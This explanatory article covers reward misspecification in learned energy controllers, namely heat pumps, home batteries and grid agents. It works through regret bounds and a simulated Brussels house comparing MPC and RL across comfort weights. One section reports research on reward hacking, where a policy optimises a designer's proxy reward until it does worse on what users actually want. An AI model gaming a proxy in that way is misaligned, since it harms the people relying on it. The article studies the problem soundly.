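# How learned controllers perform when users want something other than what the designer specified

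## Policies, rewards and whose objective counts

A learned controller is a program that runs a machine or process using a rule it learned in training. Researchers have built such controllers for heat pumps, batteries, traffic, epidemic restrictions and insulin pumps. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. An engineer writes the formula for the score before training starts. The people who later live with the controller rarely see that formula, and they may care more about warmth and less about the bill than the engineer assumed, or care about something the formula omits, such as compressor noise at night.

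### The heat pump as a decision problem

Engineers describe the task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward for every step. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, use a simulated house in Brussels with 192 square metres of floor, a family of five and a heat pump that feeds floor heating. The state includes the indoor temperature, the time and the weather. Every 15 minutes the controller picks an action, a compressor setting between zero and one, and collects a reward:

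reward = − energy − w × discomfort

Discomfort is how many degrees the room is outside a comfort band, which narrows when the family is at home. The weight w sets how much discomfort counts relative to energy use. In this study's units, w = 1 makes one hour at one degree outside the band as bad as using 4 kWh of electricity, and w = 0.1 makes it as bad as using 0.4 kWh.

A policy is a rule, here usually a trained neural network, that maps what the controller observes to what it does. Its return is the expected sum of rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between zero and one. Choosing γ means deciding how much later rewards matter. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026), a study of the same simulated house, uses γ = 0.99 per quarter-hour. At that rate, discomfort a day ahead counts 38 per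 cent as much as discomfort now, and discomfort a week ahead counts about 0.1 per cent as much.

A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. The return equals the average reward under that measure, divided by 1 − γ, so two people with different weights can agree on what a policy does and still score it differently. For the heat pump, the return is −E − wD, where E and D are the discounted totals of energy and discomfort. Changing w doesn't affect an existing policy's totals, but it changes the policy's score and can change which policy is best. The trade-off frontier is the set of outcomes in which neither total can fall unless the other rises, and w determines which point on it is best.

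At the lowest weights in the Brussels study, the controller maximizes its reward by leaving the heat pump off. The house then averages about seven degrees outside the comfort band over two weeks.

### Two ways to use the same reward

RL uses the reward during training. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each learner on 1.2 million simulated quarter-hours. One network, the critic, learned to predict the return that follows from an action in a given state, while a second network, the actor, shifted towards actions with higher predicted returns. Only the actor is installed in the house, where it turns measurements into a compressor setting in about 22 microseconds. The installed actor does not store w as a separate number, because training has already built its effect into the network's parameters.

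In model predictive control (MPC), w is an explicit part of the objective. At every step, the controller uses a model of the house and a weather forecast to search for the 24-hour plan that minimizes energy plus w times discomfort. It carries out the first quarter-hour of that plan, then starts again. In the Brussels study, computing each step took about four seconds.

If a user wants a different w, someone can edit a number in an MPC controller and the next plan will reflect it. An RL controller has to be retrained, unless the designer built a preference-conditioned policy, which is a single policy that takes the user's weights as an input. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a residential test in which the MPC controller kept updating its price of discomfort to hold the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10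 per cent on average. The RL controller kept a fixed price of $3 per degree-hour because its design offered no practical way to try other prices during operation.

The designer's reward, which papers often call the proxy reward, is the reward function the designer used for training. The user's objective, which papers often call the true reward, is the reward function that the person living with the controller would use to score it. Regret is the return the user misses by not having the best policy for their objective. It equals J(π\*) − J(π), where J is the return under the user's objective, π\* is the policy that maximises J, and π is the policy in the house. Some differences between the two reward functions are harmless. For example, doubling every term changes all the scores but not the ranking of policies. Reward misspecification means a difference that can change which policy is best.

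Designers mostly choose reward weights by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 RL studies of heating and cooling that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way. According to *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that must work across many buildings, good weights are hard to choose and performance is highly sensitive to them. Ahmed and colleagues measured electricity in euros and discomfort in degree-hours and set every weight to one, which values a degree-hour of discomfort at one euro. The field test's three dollars came from hand-tuning in simulation, and neither figure was based on asking residents.

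### A utility, a resident and a household of two

Suppose a utility wants to lower the evening peak on its network and writes a reward that penalises electricity use between five and eight o'clock. The trained policy holds every heat pump back until eight and then starts them all together, so the peak moves to a few minutes past eight. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this kind of case, in which the true reward represents the designer's own preferences and the system optimises a proxy that only approximates them. The utility failed to specify its own aim, so a survey of residents would not help. It needs a better reward, perhaps a penalty on the highest load at any hour, and a test that exposes the rebound before the policy reaches customers.

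Now suppose the utility makes that correction and the peak falls. A resident who comes home at six to a cool living room still objects. The reward correctly expresses the utility's aim, but the resident has a different one. Refining the reward further will serve the utility more exactly and may leave the resident colder. Information about the resident's weights, a temperature limit, a payment or an override could help. Thermostat programmes already allow overrides, which are manual changes to what the controller has set.

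Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The same outcome can be a failure of either kind. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. Direct alignment failed if the result dismays the developer, because the goal was too narrow to capture what the developer wanted, whereas social alignment failed if the developer learns of the polarisation and carries on. They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though they grant that different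 parties could do each job. This would often be the case with domestic heat pumps, where a manufacturer might train the policy and a utility run it, while the resident lives with it. Whether the cool living room is a failure of direct or social alignment then depends on whom one calls the operator.

Giving residents full control can leave them in conflict with each other. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) models two types of occupant, one who cares only about energy cost and one who cares only about comfort. If both share a flat with one thermostat, a controller can't find the correct setting by learning more about either of them, because there isn't one until somebody decides how to weigh one person against the other. Real occupants differ less starkly. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025)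 compared three ways of estimating a group's comfort in a shared room. None of them left more than 70 per cent of participants, on average, feeling completely neutral, though all three kept over 86.5 per cent within one point of neutral.

The household has no rule for combining its members' objectives. Welfare economics studies such rules. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a cost function for each person and look for a social cost function that combines the individual costs into one number. Their tutorial presents a theorem that guarantees such a function exists if the ranking of outcomes meets three requirements: an outcome with a lower cost for everybody must rank higher, the ranking of two outcomes must depend only on their costs to each person, and small errors in the costs must not upset the ranking. These requirements do not determine the function's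 form.

The form of the objective can matter a great deal. Hall and colleagues discuss rules for cutting back solar output when the local network cannot take all of it. For example, three homes might be able to export 2, 4 and 10 kW over a line that carries 10 kW. A rule that minimises the largest cut takes 2 kW from each home, so the smallest producer exports nothing. Proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the accepted outputs, leaves the two smaller homes untouched and cuts the largest from 10 kW to 4. A rule that minimises the total cut allows either result, since both cut 6 kW in total. Each rule is defensible, and Hall and colleagues observe that in practice the choice largely follows industry norms and conventions.

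### When overruling the user is legitimate

The resident's wishes affect other people too. If every house on a street heats at full power and charges a car at six o'clock, the local network may overload. Under rules Germany's network regulator set out in November 2023, network operators may no longer refuse to connect heat pumps and car chargers (Bundesnetzagentur, 2023). In return, they may temporarily "dim" these devices when overload threatens, but must leave at least 4.2 kW available (Verbraucherzentrale, 2024). Stromnetz Berlin's *Controllable consumer appliances* states that normal household consumption is never affected. Owners get lower network fees. The regulator's head expects interventions to remain "a necessary exception", according to Clean Energy Wire. Grid operators are also testing a more active role for these devices. *Transnet BW, Tennet und Viessmann*, from ee-news.ch,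 describes a pilot, reported in June 2026, that connected more than 100 household heat pumps to the systems of two transmission operators to help avoid congestion.

A resident whose heat pump slows down under such an order may well suffer regret as defined above, even though nobody has made a mistake. A public body set the rule, which protects the neighbours' supply, guarantees a minimum level of power and compensates the owner. A comfort weight that an engineer chose after some simulation runs has no comparable authority. Regret measures how much the user loses, but not whether anyone had the right to impose that loss.

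### How a reward misses its target

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) study reward hacking, in which a policy optimises the designer's reward until it does worse on the user's objective than an existing, acceptable policy. They sort faulty rewards into three kinds and build them into simulations of traffic, an epidemic, glucose control and a video game.

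Misweighting means that the two reward functions contain the same terms but weight them differently. A heat pump controller trained at w = 0.05 for a family that would choose 0.4 is a pure case. Another is a traffic reward that combines commute time with acceleration, a proxy for carbon emissions, and gives acceleration too little weight.

A reward can also use the wrong measure of the right goal, which Pan and colleagues call ontological misspecification. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) is meant to protect comfort by penalising the controller for each of eight zones that leaves the range from 20 to 26 °C. A fuller comfort index would include humidity and air movement, but the test system has no sensors for them, so a clammy, draughty room at 21 °C incurs no penalty. A traffic controller has the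 same problem if its reward uses average speed in place of commute time.

A reward's scope is too narrow when it measures the right thing over only part of the relevant time or space. In *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, the comfort-minded occupant's discomfort counts only during daytime hours when the occupant is present, so a freezing bedroom at three in the morning does not change the score. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

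Most RL controllers for buildings are rewarded only for comfort and low energy cost, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, so a policy can score very well while switching the compressor on and off more often than real hardware could sustain. They added compressor wear to the reward in euros. A compressor that costs about €2,000 and lasts about 150,000 starts loses 1.33 cents of its value per start. With this reward, one learning algorithm found a policy that kept the compressor running at varying power and never restarted it. Another started it 4.29 times a day in the peak heating period, compared with 1.07 for the standard controller. The extra starts cost only about four cents a day, which is a weak deterrent. After adding a missing term, designers may still have to settle how much weight to give it.

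A missing term is mathematically the same as a term with zero weight, but users can't correct it the way they can correct a bad weight. A slider between cost and comfort lets a resident change how the two are balanced, but if the reward omits the compressor, no position on the slider directly protects it. Pan and colleagues classify their epidemic reward, which ignores political cost, as ontological misspecification, although it omits a concern entirely rather than measuring it badly. Some omissions do no harm. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes a ventilation controller whose reward contains only temperature, while a separate rule blocks any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. Judging such a system requires reading the reward together with the rules around it.

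The glucose case in Pan and colleagues shows that the kind of error in a reward is a separate question from whose aim counts. The designer's reward penalises medical risk, but a patient with little money may prefer the treatment with the lowest expected cost, counting both insulin and hospital visits. The same reward can therefore be accurate for one patient and misspecified for another.

### Expectations in place of a true reward

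So far, the user has had an objective that somebody could in principle write as a reward. In their 2024 conference paper *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan instead propose that a person starts with expectations about behaviour, then writes a reward they believe will produce it. Each expectation names a set of states, a relation such as "equals" or "more than", and a number between zero and one, and it limits how much of the policy's occupancy may fall in those states. For example, "Never below 18 °C while we are home" becomes an occupancy of exactly zero for states in which the home is occupied and colder than 18 °C.

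The person also has beliefs about how the system works, which may be false. A reward is "human-sufficient" if every policy the person thinks the system might choose would meet all the expectations in the world as the person imagines it. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the real world breaks an expectation. For example, a resident might want a warm kitchen at seven and a silent compressor at night. The resident believes the house warms up in half an hour, so they assume the system won't run at night and deliberately leave noise out of the reward. But floor heating responds slowly, so the best policy under that reward may start the compressor at three.

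Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward both looks right to the person specifying it and produces the outcome that person wants. In their example, a supervisor wants a machine to press the switch that leads to a safe state but has mixed up the two switches, so any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the machine to the unsafe state. Searching for a single true reward behind the stated one must fail here, but the supervisor's expectation ("end up in the safe state") still applies unchanged in the real world. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) extends the idea to subgoals that the user never specified.

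The account has two limits when applied to home energy. It assumes that the user writes the reward, so it fits the utility that mishandled its own evening peak better than the resident who disagrees with the utility. It also treats an expectation as either met or broken, so under "never below 18 °C", five minutes at 17.9 °C and a week at 5 °C are the same failure. Measuring how much worse the second is still requires a user's objective and a measure of regret. But comparing two formulas would miss the problem of the resident with the slow floor, whose weights were right but who misunderstood the house.

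## What a user loses under weights chosen by someone else

Regret is the gap between the best return a user could have had and the return they get, so it can't be negative. It is zero whenever the installed policy is one of the user's best, even if the designer chose quite different weights. Harremoës (2017), in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization*, takes this definition from Savage (1951) and applies it to someone who acts as if the world were in one state when it is in another. With a heat pump, the mistake is about the user's weights rather than the state of the world, but the algebra is the same.

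A designer who doesn't know those weights can't calculate the regret, but can still put a ceiling on it.

### A ceiling from the largest difference

Suppose the user's and designer's rewards differ by at most ε for every state and action. Let J_u and J_d be the returns under these two rewards, and let π_u and π_d be the policies that maximise J_u and J_d.

Start by scoring any one policy both ways. The two scores differ by at most ε in the first step, γε in the second and γ²ε in the third. These differences add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), so J_u and J_d are never further apart than that. Three inequalities then give the result:

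J_u(π_u) ≤ J_d(π_u) + ε/(1 − γ)

J_d(π_u) ≤ J_d(π_d)

J_d(π_d) ≤ J_u(π_d) + ε/(1 − γ)

The middle inequality holds because no policy beats π_d under the designer's reward. Chaining the inequalities gives a regret, J_u(π_u) − J_u(π_d), of at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves the same limit for every starting state and first action.

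Nobody can derive a lower ceiling on the user's loss from ε alone. A designer may be almost indifferent between two actions, while the user rates one ε higher than the designer does and the other ε lower. If the designer's policy picks the second, the user loses about 2ε at every step. With γ = 0.99, these losses add up to about 200ε, which is the ceiling.

Regret is often far below the upper bound, because ε is the largest difference over all states, including those the house never enters. Two rewards might differ greatly for a living room at 45 °C, but that adds no regret if the room never gets that hot. Changes that don't affect which policy is best, such as doubling every term, also increase ε, which is why *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) standardises rewards before bounding regret by the distance between them.

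When the two rewards contain the same terms and differ only in their weights, ε is at most the distance between the weights times the maximum size of the terms. Barreto and colleagues use this to bound the loss from a library of policies trained at different weights. Their controller predicts what each policy would return under the new user's weights, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Apart from prediction errors, the bound on its loss depends on the distance from the user's weights to the nearest weights in the library. A manufacturer could therefore calculate how closely to space the library's weights to keep every customer's loss below a chosen limit, though the bound may be too loose to be very useful.

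### Regret as the gap between a curve and its tangent

A weighted sum also makes it possible to calculate regret exactly. The return of a heat pump policy is −E − wD, where E is total energy use, D is total discomfort and w is the weight on discomfort. Its graph against w is a straight line that starts at −E and has slope −D. The line for a policy that never heats starts at zero and falls steeply. The line for a policy that keeps the house warm starts lower, because the policy uses electricity, but is nearly flat.

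Let V\*(w) be the best achievable return at weight w, which is the height of the highest line there. This curve is convex, meaning that a line segment joining two points on it never passes below it. To see why, take two weights a and b and a weight m = λa + (1 − λ)b between them, and let π be the best policy at m. Because the return of π is a straight line in w, V\*(m) equals λ times its return at a plus (1 − λ) times its return at b. Those two returns are at most V\*(a) and V\*(b), so V\*(m) ≤ λV\*(a) + (1 − λ)V\*(b), which is the definition of convexity.

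*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) draws this curve as the upper surface of a set of lines. With a finite number of states and actions, the curve consists of straight pieces that meet at corners. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proves both properties differently, using the equations that define the optimal value of each state.

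Now suppose the designer trains the best policy for weight w_d. Its line touches the curve at w_d and is nowhere above it, so it is a tangent. (At a corner, several lines touch the curve, and the policy's line is one of them.) A user with weight w_u gets the height of the tangent at w_u and could have had the height of the curve:

regret = V\*(w_u) − [V\*(w_d) − (w_u − w_d) × D_d]

Here D_d is the total discomfort under the designer's policy. Harremoës derives the same geometric picture, in which regret is the vertical distance between a curve and its tangent. When the reward has more than two terms, the lines become planes.

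The loss depends on how much the curve bends between the two weights. Where it is straight, a user's weight can be far from the designer's without any loss. With the formula, someone who knows a policy's totals can also score it for any user without running the house again. Barreto and colleagues predict such totals separately for each term and call them successor features.

### Flat stretches and jumps

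Park and colleagues use an example small enough to work by hand, with one state and three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) points on two terms. If the first term has weight p and the second has weight 1 − p, the actions earn 3p, 3(1 − p) and 1 per step. The first action is best when p is above one half, and the second is best when p is below it.

A designer who assumes p = 0.51 trains the same policy as one who assumes p = 1, and a user with p = 0.9 has zero regret under that policy. If the designer assumes 0.49 instead, the best policy switches to the second action, and the user earns 0.3 per step out of a possible 2.7. Lowering the designer's weight from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore reduces the user's return by almost nine-tenths.

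Regret can jump when the designer's weight changes, but not when the designer's weight stays fixed and the user's varies. With the designer's weight at 0.51 and the user's at 0.49, the user earns 1.47 per step instead of 1.53. This loss is zero at the corner and grows steadily as the user's weight moves away from it.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a paper about language models, gives the general conditions. When a reward changes, the optimal values move by at most the largest change in the reward divided by 1 − γ, but the best policy can switch abruptly wherever two actions are nearly tied. The designer's own return hardly changes at the switch, so a designer who watches only the training score will probably miss it.

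No value of p selects the third action, (1, 1), although some users might want a little of both terms. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who would rather extract some of both minerals than a larger amount of one, so that both groups of clients are partly satisfied. Such a preference isn't a weighted sum, so the tangent formula doesn't apply to it.

### Twelve weights for one heat pump

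The simulated Brussels house is a standard case in BOPTEST, a public framework for comparing building controllers on detailed simulations. Liebeskind and colleagues tested twelve weights in it, from 0.02 to 2, each about one and a half times the one before. At each weight they ran an MPC controller and two RL algorithms, DDPG and SAC. SAC's training objective rewards randomness in the choice of action. Xu proves that such a reward can make abrupt policy switches gradual, though it lowers the return somewhat.

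For each learning algorithm and weight, the team searched 128 combinations of training settings and then trained five copies from different random starts. This makes it less likely that a weight did badly only because it was trained with settings that suited a different weight. The comfort band was centred on 22.5 °C. Its half-width varied between test periods, from 0.5 to 3 degrees when the family was at home and from 3 to 10 degrees otherwise. The results are averages over three 14-day periods outside the summer that the team did not use for training or tuning.

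A controller's score is 48E + wC, where lower is better. E is electricity use in kWh per square metre over the two weeks, C is discomfort in degree-hours, and w is the weight on discomfort. Neither E nor C is discounted over time. The factor of 48 comes from dividing energy by a reference rate of half a kWh per square metre per day, which is 1/48 kWh per square metre per hour. For a house of this size, one point equals 4 kWh.

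The MPC controller set to w = 2 had E = 2.16 and C = 6.47. With the heat pump off, E is zero and C is 2,390. The house's standard controller, which follows the lower edge of the comfort band and has no weight to set, had E = 2.50 and C = 59.06. The scores in the table and the calculations from here on are this reference's own, based on the published figures.

| User's weight | Never heating | MPC set to w = 2 | Standard controller |
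|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48 | 104 | 121 |
| 0.046 | 110 | 104 | 123 |
| 0.07 | 168 | 104 | 124 |
| 2 | 4,780 | 117 | 238 |

A user with w = 2 who gets the unheated house incurs a penalty of 4,780 points, compared with 117 under the best controller in the table, a regret of about 4,663. A user with w = 0.02 who gets the warm house incurs 104 points, compared with 48 under the best controller for them, a regret of 56. This second user has paid for about 415 kWh of electricity and received comfort worth only about 191 kWh to them. Both regrets would be larger if a better policy exists outside the table.

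The tangents explain the imbalance. The cost of never heating rises by 2,390 points for each unit of w and has no upper limit. The warm house costs 104 points in electricity plus 6.47 for each unit of w. A user kept warm unnecessarily can therefore lose at most 104 points, which is the whole electricity bill and the loss to someone who puts no value on comfort.

How lopsided the losses look depends on the unit. In points, which are units of electricity, the comfort-minded user loses 83 times as much as the frugal one. Dividing each regret by the user's own w converts it to degree-hours, which gives about 2,330 for the comfort-minded user and 2,800 for the frugal one. The frugal user's figure is so high because that user gives each degree-hour very little weight, so it takes many of them to equal a modest amount of electricity. Ratios avoid the choice of unit. The comfort-minded user's point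 total is 41 times the lowest in the table for that weight, and the frugal user's is 2.2 times the lowest for theirs. By this measure, being left cold is still much worse than being overheated, but the gap between the two users is smaller than it is in points.

The general ceiling does not reflect the imbalance, because it depends only on the size of the difference between the rewards and is the same whichever of them belongs to the user. The two weights differ by 1.98 and the unheated house averages 7.1 degrees outside the band, so ε is at least 14 and the ceiling on the average loss per step is at least 28. The comfort-minded user actually loses about 14 per step, and the frugal user loses 0.17.

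Here too, the loss stays flat over a range of weights and then changes abruptly. The MPC controller never heats at the four lowest weights, from 0.02 to 0.07, but does at the fifth, 0.107. A user with w = 2 therefore suffers exactly the same loss at each of the four lowest weights, and their house stays just as cold even when the designer more than triples the weight from 0.02 to 0.07.

### When the user's own weight gives a worse controller

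A user with w = 0.07 does better with the MPC controller set to w = 2 than with the one set to their own 0.07. The controller set to 0.07 leaves the heat pump off and scores 168, where lower is better. The one set to 2 scores 104, and even the standard controller scores 124. By the published figures, the warm house scores better than the unheated one for any user whose w is above about 0.043.

This can happen because MPC does not always find the best policy for the weight it is given. The controller plans only 24 hours ahead and, as Liebeskind and colleagues note, has no terminal cost, a term that values the state of the house when the plan ends. When the house is cold, much of the first day's heat goes into the floor and walls and warms the rooms after the plan ends, so the plan counts all of the electricity but only part of the benefit. If, for example, some amount of heating prevents 100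 degree-hours of discomfort, 40 of them on the first day, the controller counts only those 40 and acts as though the user's weight were less than half its true value. It leaves the heat pump off, and 15 minutes later it repeats the calculation for a house that is still cold. At w = 2, the first day's comfort is enough to justify the electricity, and the house stays warm.

The explanation is plausible and fits evidence from elsewhere, but the study did not test it with a longer horizon. *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC* (2026) examines a system that produces heat and electricity and can store heat. Adding a condition on how each plan must end gave the same performance with a horizon about a hundred times shorter. The paper also found that each plan scheduled a discharge of the heat store for its final hours, but constant replanning kept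 moving the horizon forward, so the discharge never took place.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a controller with limited abilities should often have a different reward from its designer's. They simulated a bird that looked for worms in three corridors and sometimes had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. When it planned fewer steps ahead, it ate more worms if it also earned a reward for actions it had not tried recently. In some cases, this added reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. The benefit disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead.

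In a second experiment, the bird could plan any distance ahead but could not see a worm until it reached the worm's location. Rewarded only for eating, it did far worse than a bird that moved at random. With the best reward, which put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on trying neglected actions, it ate about twelve times as many worms as the random bird. Setting w = 2 for a user whose weight is 0.07 works similarly, by making the benefits within the planned period large enough to trigger the heating.

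A different reward can offset an inaccurate model as well as short planning. *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that MPC can produce the best policy for the real system even when its model is wrong, if someone adjusts the cost of each step and the terminal cost appropriately. The right weight to enter in the controller may then differ from the user's own weight. Finding it requires testing how the controller behaves, because asking users how much they value comfort would not reveal it.

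The learned controllers in Brussels appear to have a similar problem, although they have no 24-hour cut-off. When the training weight rises from w = 0.375 to w = 2, their energy use rises by 5 and 9 per cent while discomfort falls to about a seventh. For a user with w = 0.375, learners trained at that weight therefore score roughly 130, while those trained at w = 2 score about 107. The cause is unclear. Discounting may contribute by making learners give less weight to later outcomes, and so may the fact that they can't measure the heat stored in the building and have no memory from which to infer it.

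The published slopes of the trade-off frontier support the same conclusion. If the controllers at two neighbouring weights were both optimal, the extra energy used per degree-hour avoided in moving from one to the other, converted to points, would lie between the two weights. For weights between 0.05 and 0.4, the lowest figure Liebeskind and colleagues report is 0.0004 kWh per square metre, or 0.019 points, which is less than half of 0.05. At least one controller therefore missed a gain in comfort that was worth more than twice the added energy penalty under its own reward.

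### The weight compared with the algorithm

Energy use and discomfort both change most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. Above that range, a user can tell little from the electricity bill about which weight the designer chose, but one who values comfort can still lose a good deal. With MPC, a user with w = 2 incurs a penalty of 117 points under the right weight and about 129 if the designer sets 0.375. With the learned controllers, the same mismatch raises the penalty from about 130 to nearly 290.

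The choice of algorithm matters less than the choice of weight. At w = 2, the three algorithms differ by at most 2 per cent in energy use, although SAC and DDPG leave about twice as much discomfort as MPC. For a user with that weight, the total penalty is 117 points with MPC, 127 with SAC and 131 with DDPG. The worst choice of algorithm therefore adds about 12 per cent to the penalty, while the worst choice of weight multiplies it by 41.

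The algorithms also reach similar trade-offs between energy and comfort, with some exceptions. One controller dominates another if it uses no more energy and causes no more discomfort, so switching to it would not harm any user, whatever their weight. Over the weights at which every controller heats, the trade-offs available from MPC dominated 12 of SAC's 24 results and 17 of DDPG's, mostly in the two cold test periods. In the mildest period, SAC's trade-offs dominated six of the eight MPC results. MPC had better information than the learners, including exact forecasts of the heat given off by people and appliances, and its engineers had fitted its model to the same simulation it controlled. All the results come from one house in one climate, and a building that holds less heat might need a different range of weights.

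Even in this house, different algorithms can behave quite differently at the same w, especially between 0.02 and 0.16. The learned controllers start heating at lower weights than MPC does. So if an engineer takes w = 0.07 from a learned controller that heats the house and uses it in the MPC controller, the heating will switch off.

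## Energy controllers scored on objectives they were not trained for

Researchers can measure how much a mismatched reward worsens a controller's performance for a user by training a policy on one reward, freezing it and scoring it on another. For comparison, they also need to run the same tests on a policy trained for the user's objective. Few energy studies report both scores.

### A power grid trained without damping

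In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026) simulate a small transmission network with three generators and three loads. At each step, the controller can change a generator's power or voltage, switch a line, or do nothing. All ten agents lose reward for overloaded lines, for overloads that would follow if any one line failed, and for the cost of their own actions. Five agents also receive a reward of 20 times the damping ratio, which measures how quickly oscillations in the network die away. For an oscillation with decay rate s and angular frequency ω, the ratio is s/√(s² + ω²), and the reward uses the slowest-fading oscillation. The other five agents get no reward for damping but otherwise have the same setup and the same five random seeds.

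The team then scored all ten agents with the damping weight at 20, on 500 sequences of load changes held out of training. The agents that had never received a damping reward averaged between 51.2 and 53.0 points, and the others between 56.6 and 58.9. The two group averages differ by 5.6 points.

The loss of 5.6 points is about 10 per cent of the better score. However, every agent's total includes 20 points, one per step, for keeping the simulated network running. Without those points, the loss is 15 per cent. Physical units are more informative. An agent would earn 5.6 points from a damping ratio 1.4 percentage points higher throughout a run.

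The loss occurred because only the agents trained with the damping reward used generator voltages, the usual means of improving damping. For the other agents, changing a voltage lowered their score and earned them little in return. Both groups kept overloads negligible, so the extra damping seems to have reduced security only slightly, if at all. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not score the damping-trained agents on the reward without damping, so the loss in that direction is unknown, though it is probably small.

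### Cheap electricity and clean electricity

A home battery can serve one of its owner's aims at the expense of another. Suppose it takes 1 kWh from the grid and later gives back η kWh, where η is below one because some energy is lost as heat. Let p be the price of electricity and m the marginal emission factor, which is the carbon dioxide caused by one more kWh of demand. Then:

the bill falls if p when charging < η × p when discharging

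emissions fall if m when charging < η × m when discharging

The first condition can hold without the second. For example, a battery with η = 0.9 might buy 10 kWh at night for 10 cents per kWh, while a coal plant that emits 900 grams per kWh meets the extra demand. In the evening, the battery returns 9 kWh, replacing power that costs 30 cents per kWh and comes from a gas plant that emits 400 grams per kWh. The owner saves $1.70, but emissions rise by 5.4 kg. Even if the gas plant also met the extra demand at night, emissions would rise by 0.4 kg because of the storage losses.

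In *Unintended Effects of Residential Energy Storage on Emissions*, Babacan, Abdulla and colleagues (2018) modelled households with batteries in 16 large US utility territories. Minimising the bill mostly raised emissions in all three operating modes they considered. When they ran the batteries to minimise emissions instead, average household emissions fell by 2.2 to 6.4 per cent, at a cost equivalent to between $180 and $5,160 per tonne avoided. *Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems under self-consumption* (Sacilotto, Bernardelli and Gualandi, 2026) reports similar results from a 2020 study of 22 regions by Olivieri and McConky. In that study, scheduling a household battery for cost alone cut energy costs by 34 per cent on average but raised emissions by 7.1 per cent, with increases in 20 of the regions. Neither study used a learned policy, but better learning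 would not remove the conflict because it comes from the objectives.

The two aims align when electricity is cheap at the hours when extra demand causes little carbon, and when the difference in carbon between charging and discharging is large enough to make up for storage losses. To help align them, utilities would need to make electricity cheaper when the grid is generating low-carbon power, according to a news release from UC San Diego, where Babacan and colleagues did their work. The mix of power plants also matters. E&E News' *Batteries could worsen CO2 emissions* describes research on the US Midwest grid in which adding 3 gigawatts of storage could raise emissions by as much as 6,000 extra cars would. Raising the share of wind and solar power by eight percentage points could reverse the effect.

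Charging only from spare rooftop solar power also brings the aims closer together. Sacilotto and colleagues used measured electricity use from 794 Swiss households, with Italian weather and grid data, to simulate a common rule that stores spare solar power and uses it when the panels no longer cover demand. Over 318 days, the rule saved the median house €137 after battery wear and avoided 318 kg of carbon dioxide from imported electricity. But solar power that doesn't go into the battery goes to the grid, where it can replace output from a gas plant. When the team credited households for these exports at the marginal emissions factor, the rule's benefit in Milan was only 108 kg, and in 4 per cent of houses the rule was worse than having no battery.

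A designer and a customer who both ask for low emissions could still want very different policies, because the designer must choose between average and marginal emission factors and decide whether exports count. With average factors, the best possible schedule avoids only 19 kg more emissions than the simple rule in the median house. With marginal factors, it avoids 137 kg more, partly by charging about 450 kWh from the grid at cleaner hours. If exports also count, the best schedule charges about 4,200 kWh from the grid and cycles the battery 1.6 times a day, regardless of the household's demand.

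Sacilotto and colleagues scored each optimised schedule only on the objective it optimised, so their results don't show how much carbon the cheapest schedule emits. Nweye and Nagy (2024), in *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings*, likewise don't show how learned controllers perform on objectives they weren't trained for. They used CityLearn, an open simulator of homes with batteries and heat pumps, to train separate agents for cost and for emissions in one house in Austin, Texas. The best cost-trained agent cut the bill by 6.7 per cent over 17 days, compared with solar panels and no battery control. One emissions-trained agent failed at the objective it was trained for, raising emissions by about 3 per cent. The carbon intensity of the Texas grid hardly varied in that period, so shifting grid electricity from one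 hour to another could save almost no carbon and still lost some energy.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Holistic Power Optimization Approach for Microgrid Control*, trained a controller for a 1,000 kWh battery that serves a US district with solar panels. Their reward combines cost, carbon, peak load and battery wear, and they also trained versions with one term removed. In this district, the version without the carbon term still pursued low costs, and this achieved a fair part of the carbon savings. It saved about 2.9 tonnes of carbon a year, and the full reward saved 2.3 times as much. The version without the price term still pursued low carbon but achieved almost none of the financial savings, as the full reward saved about 76 times as much money.

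### Comfort by weight and by definition

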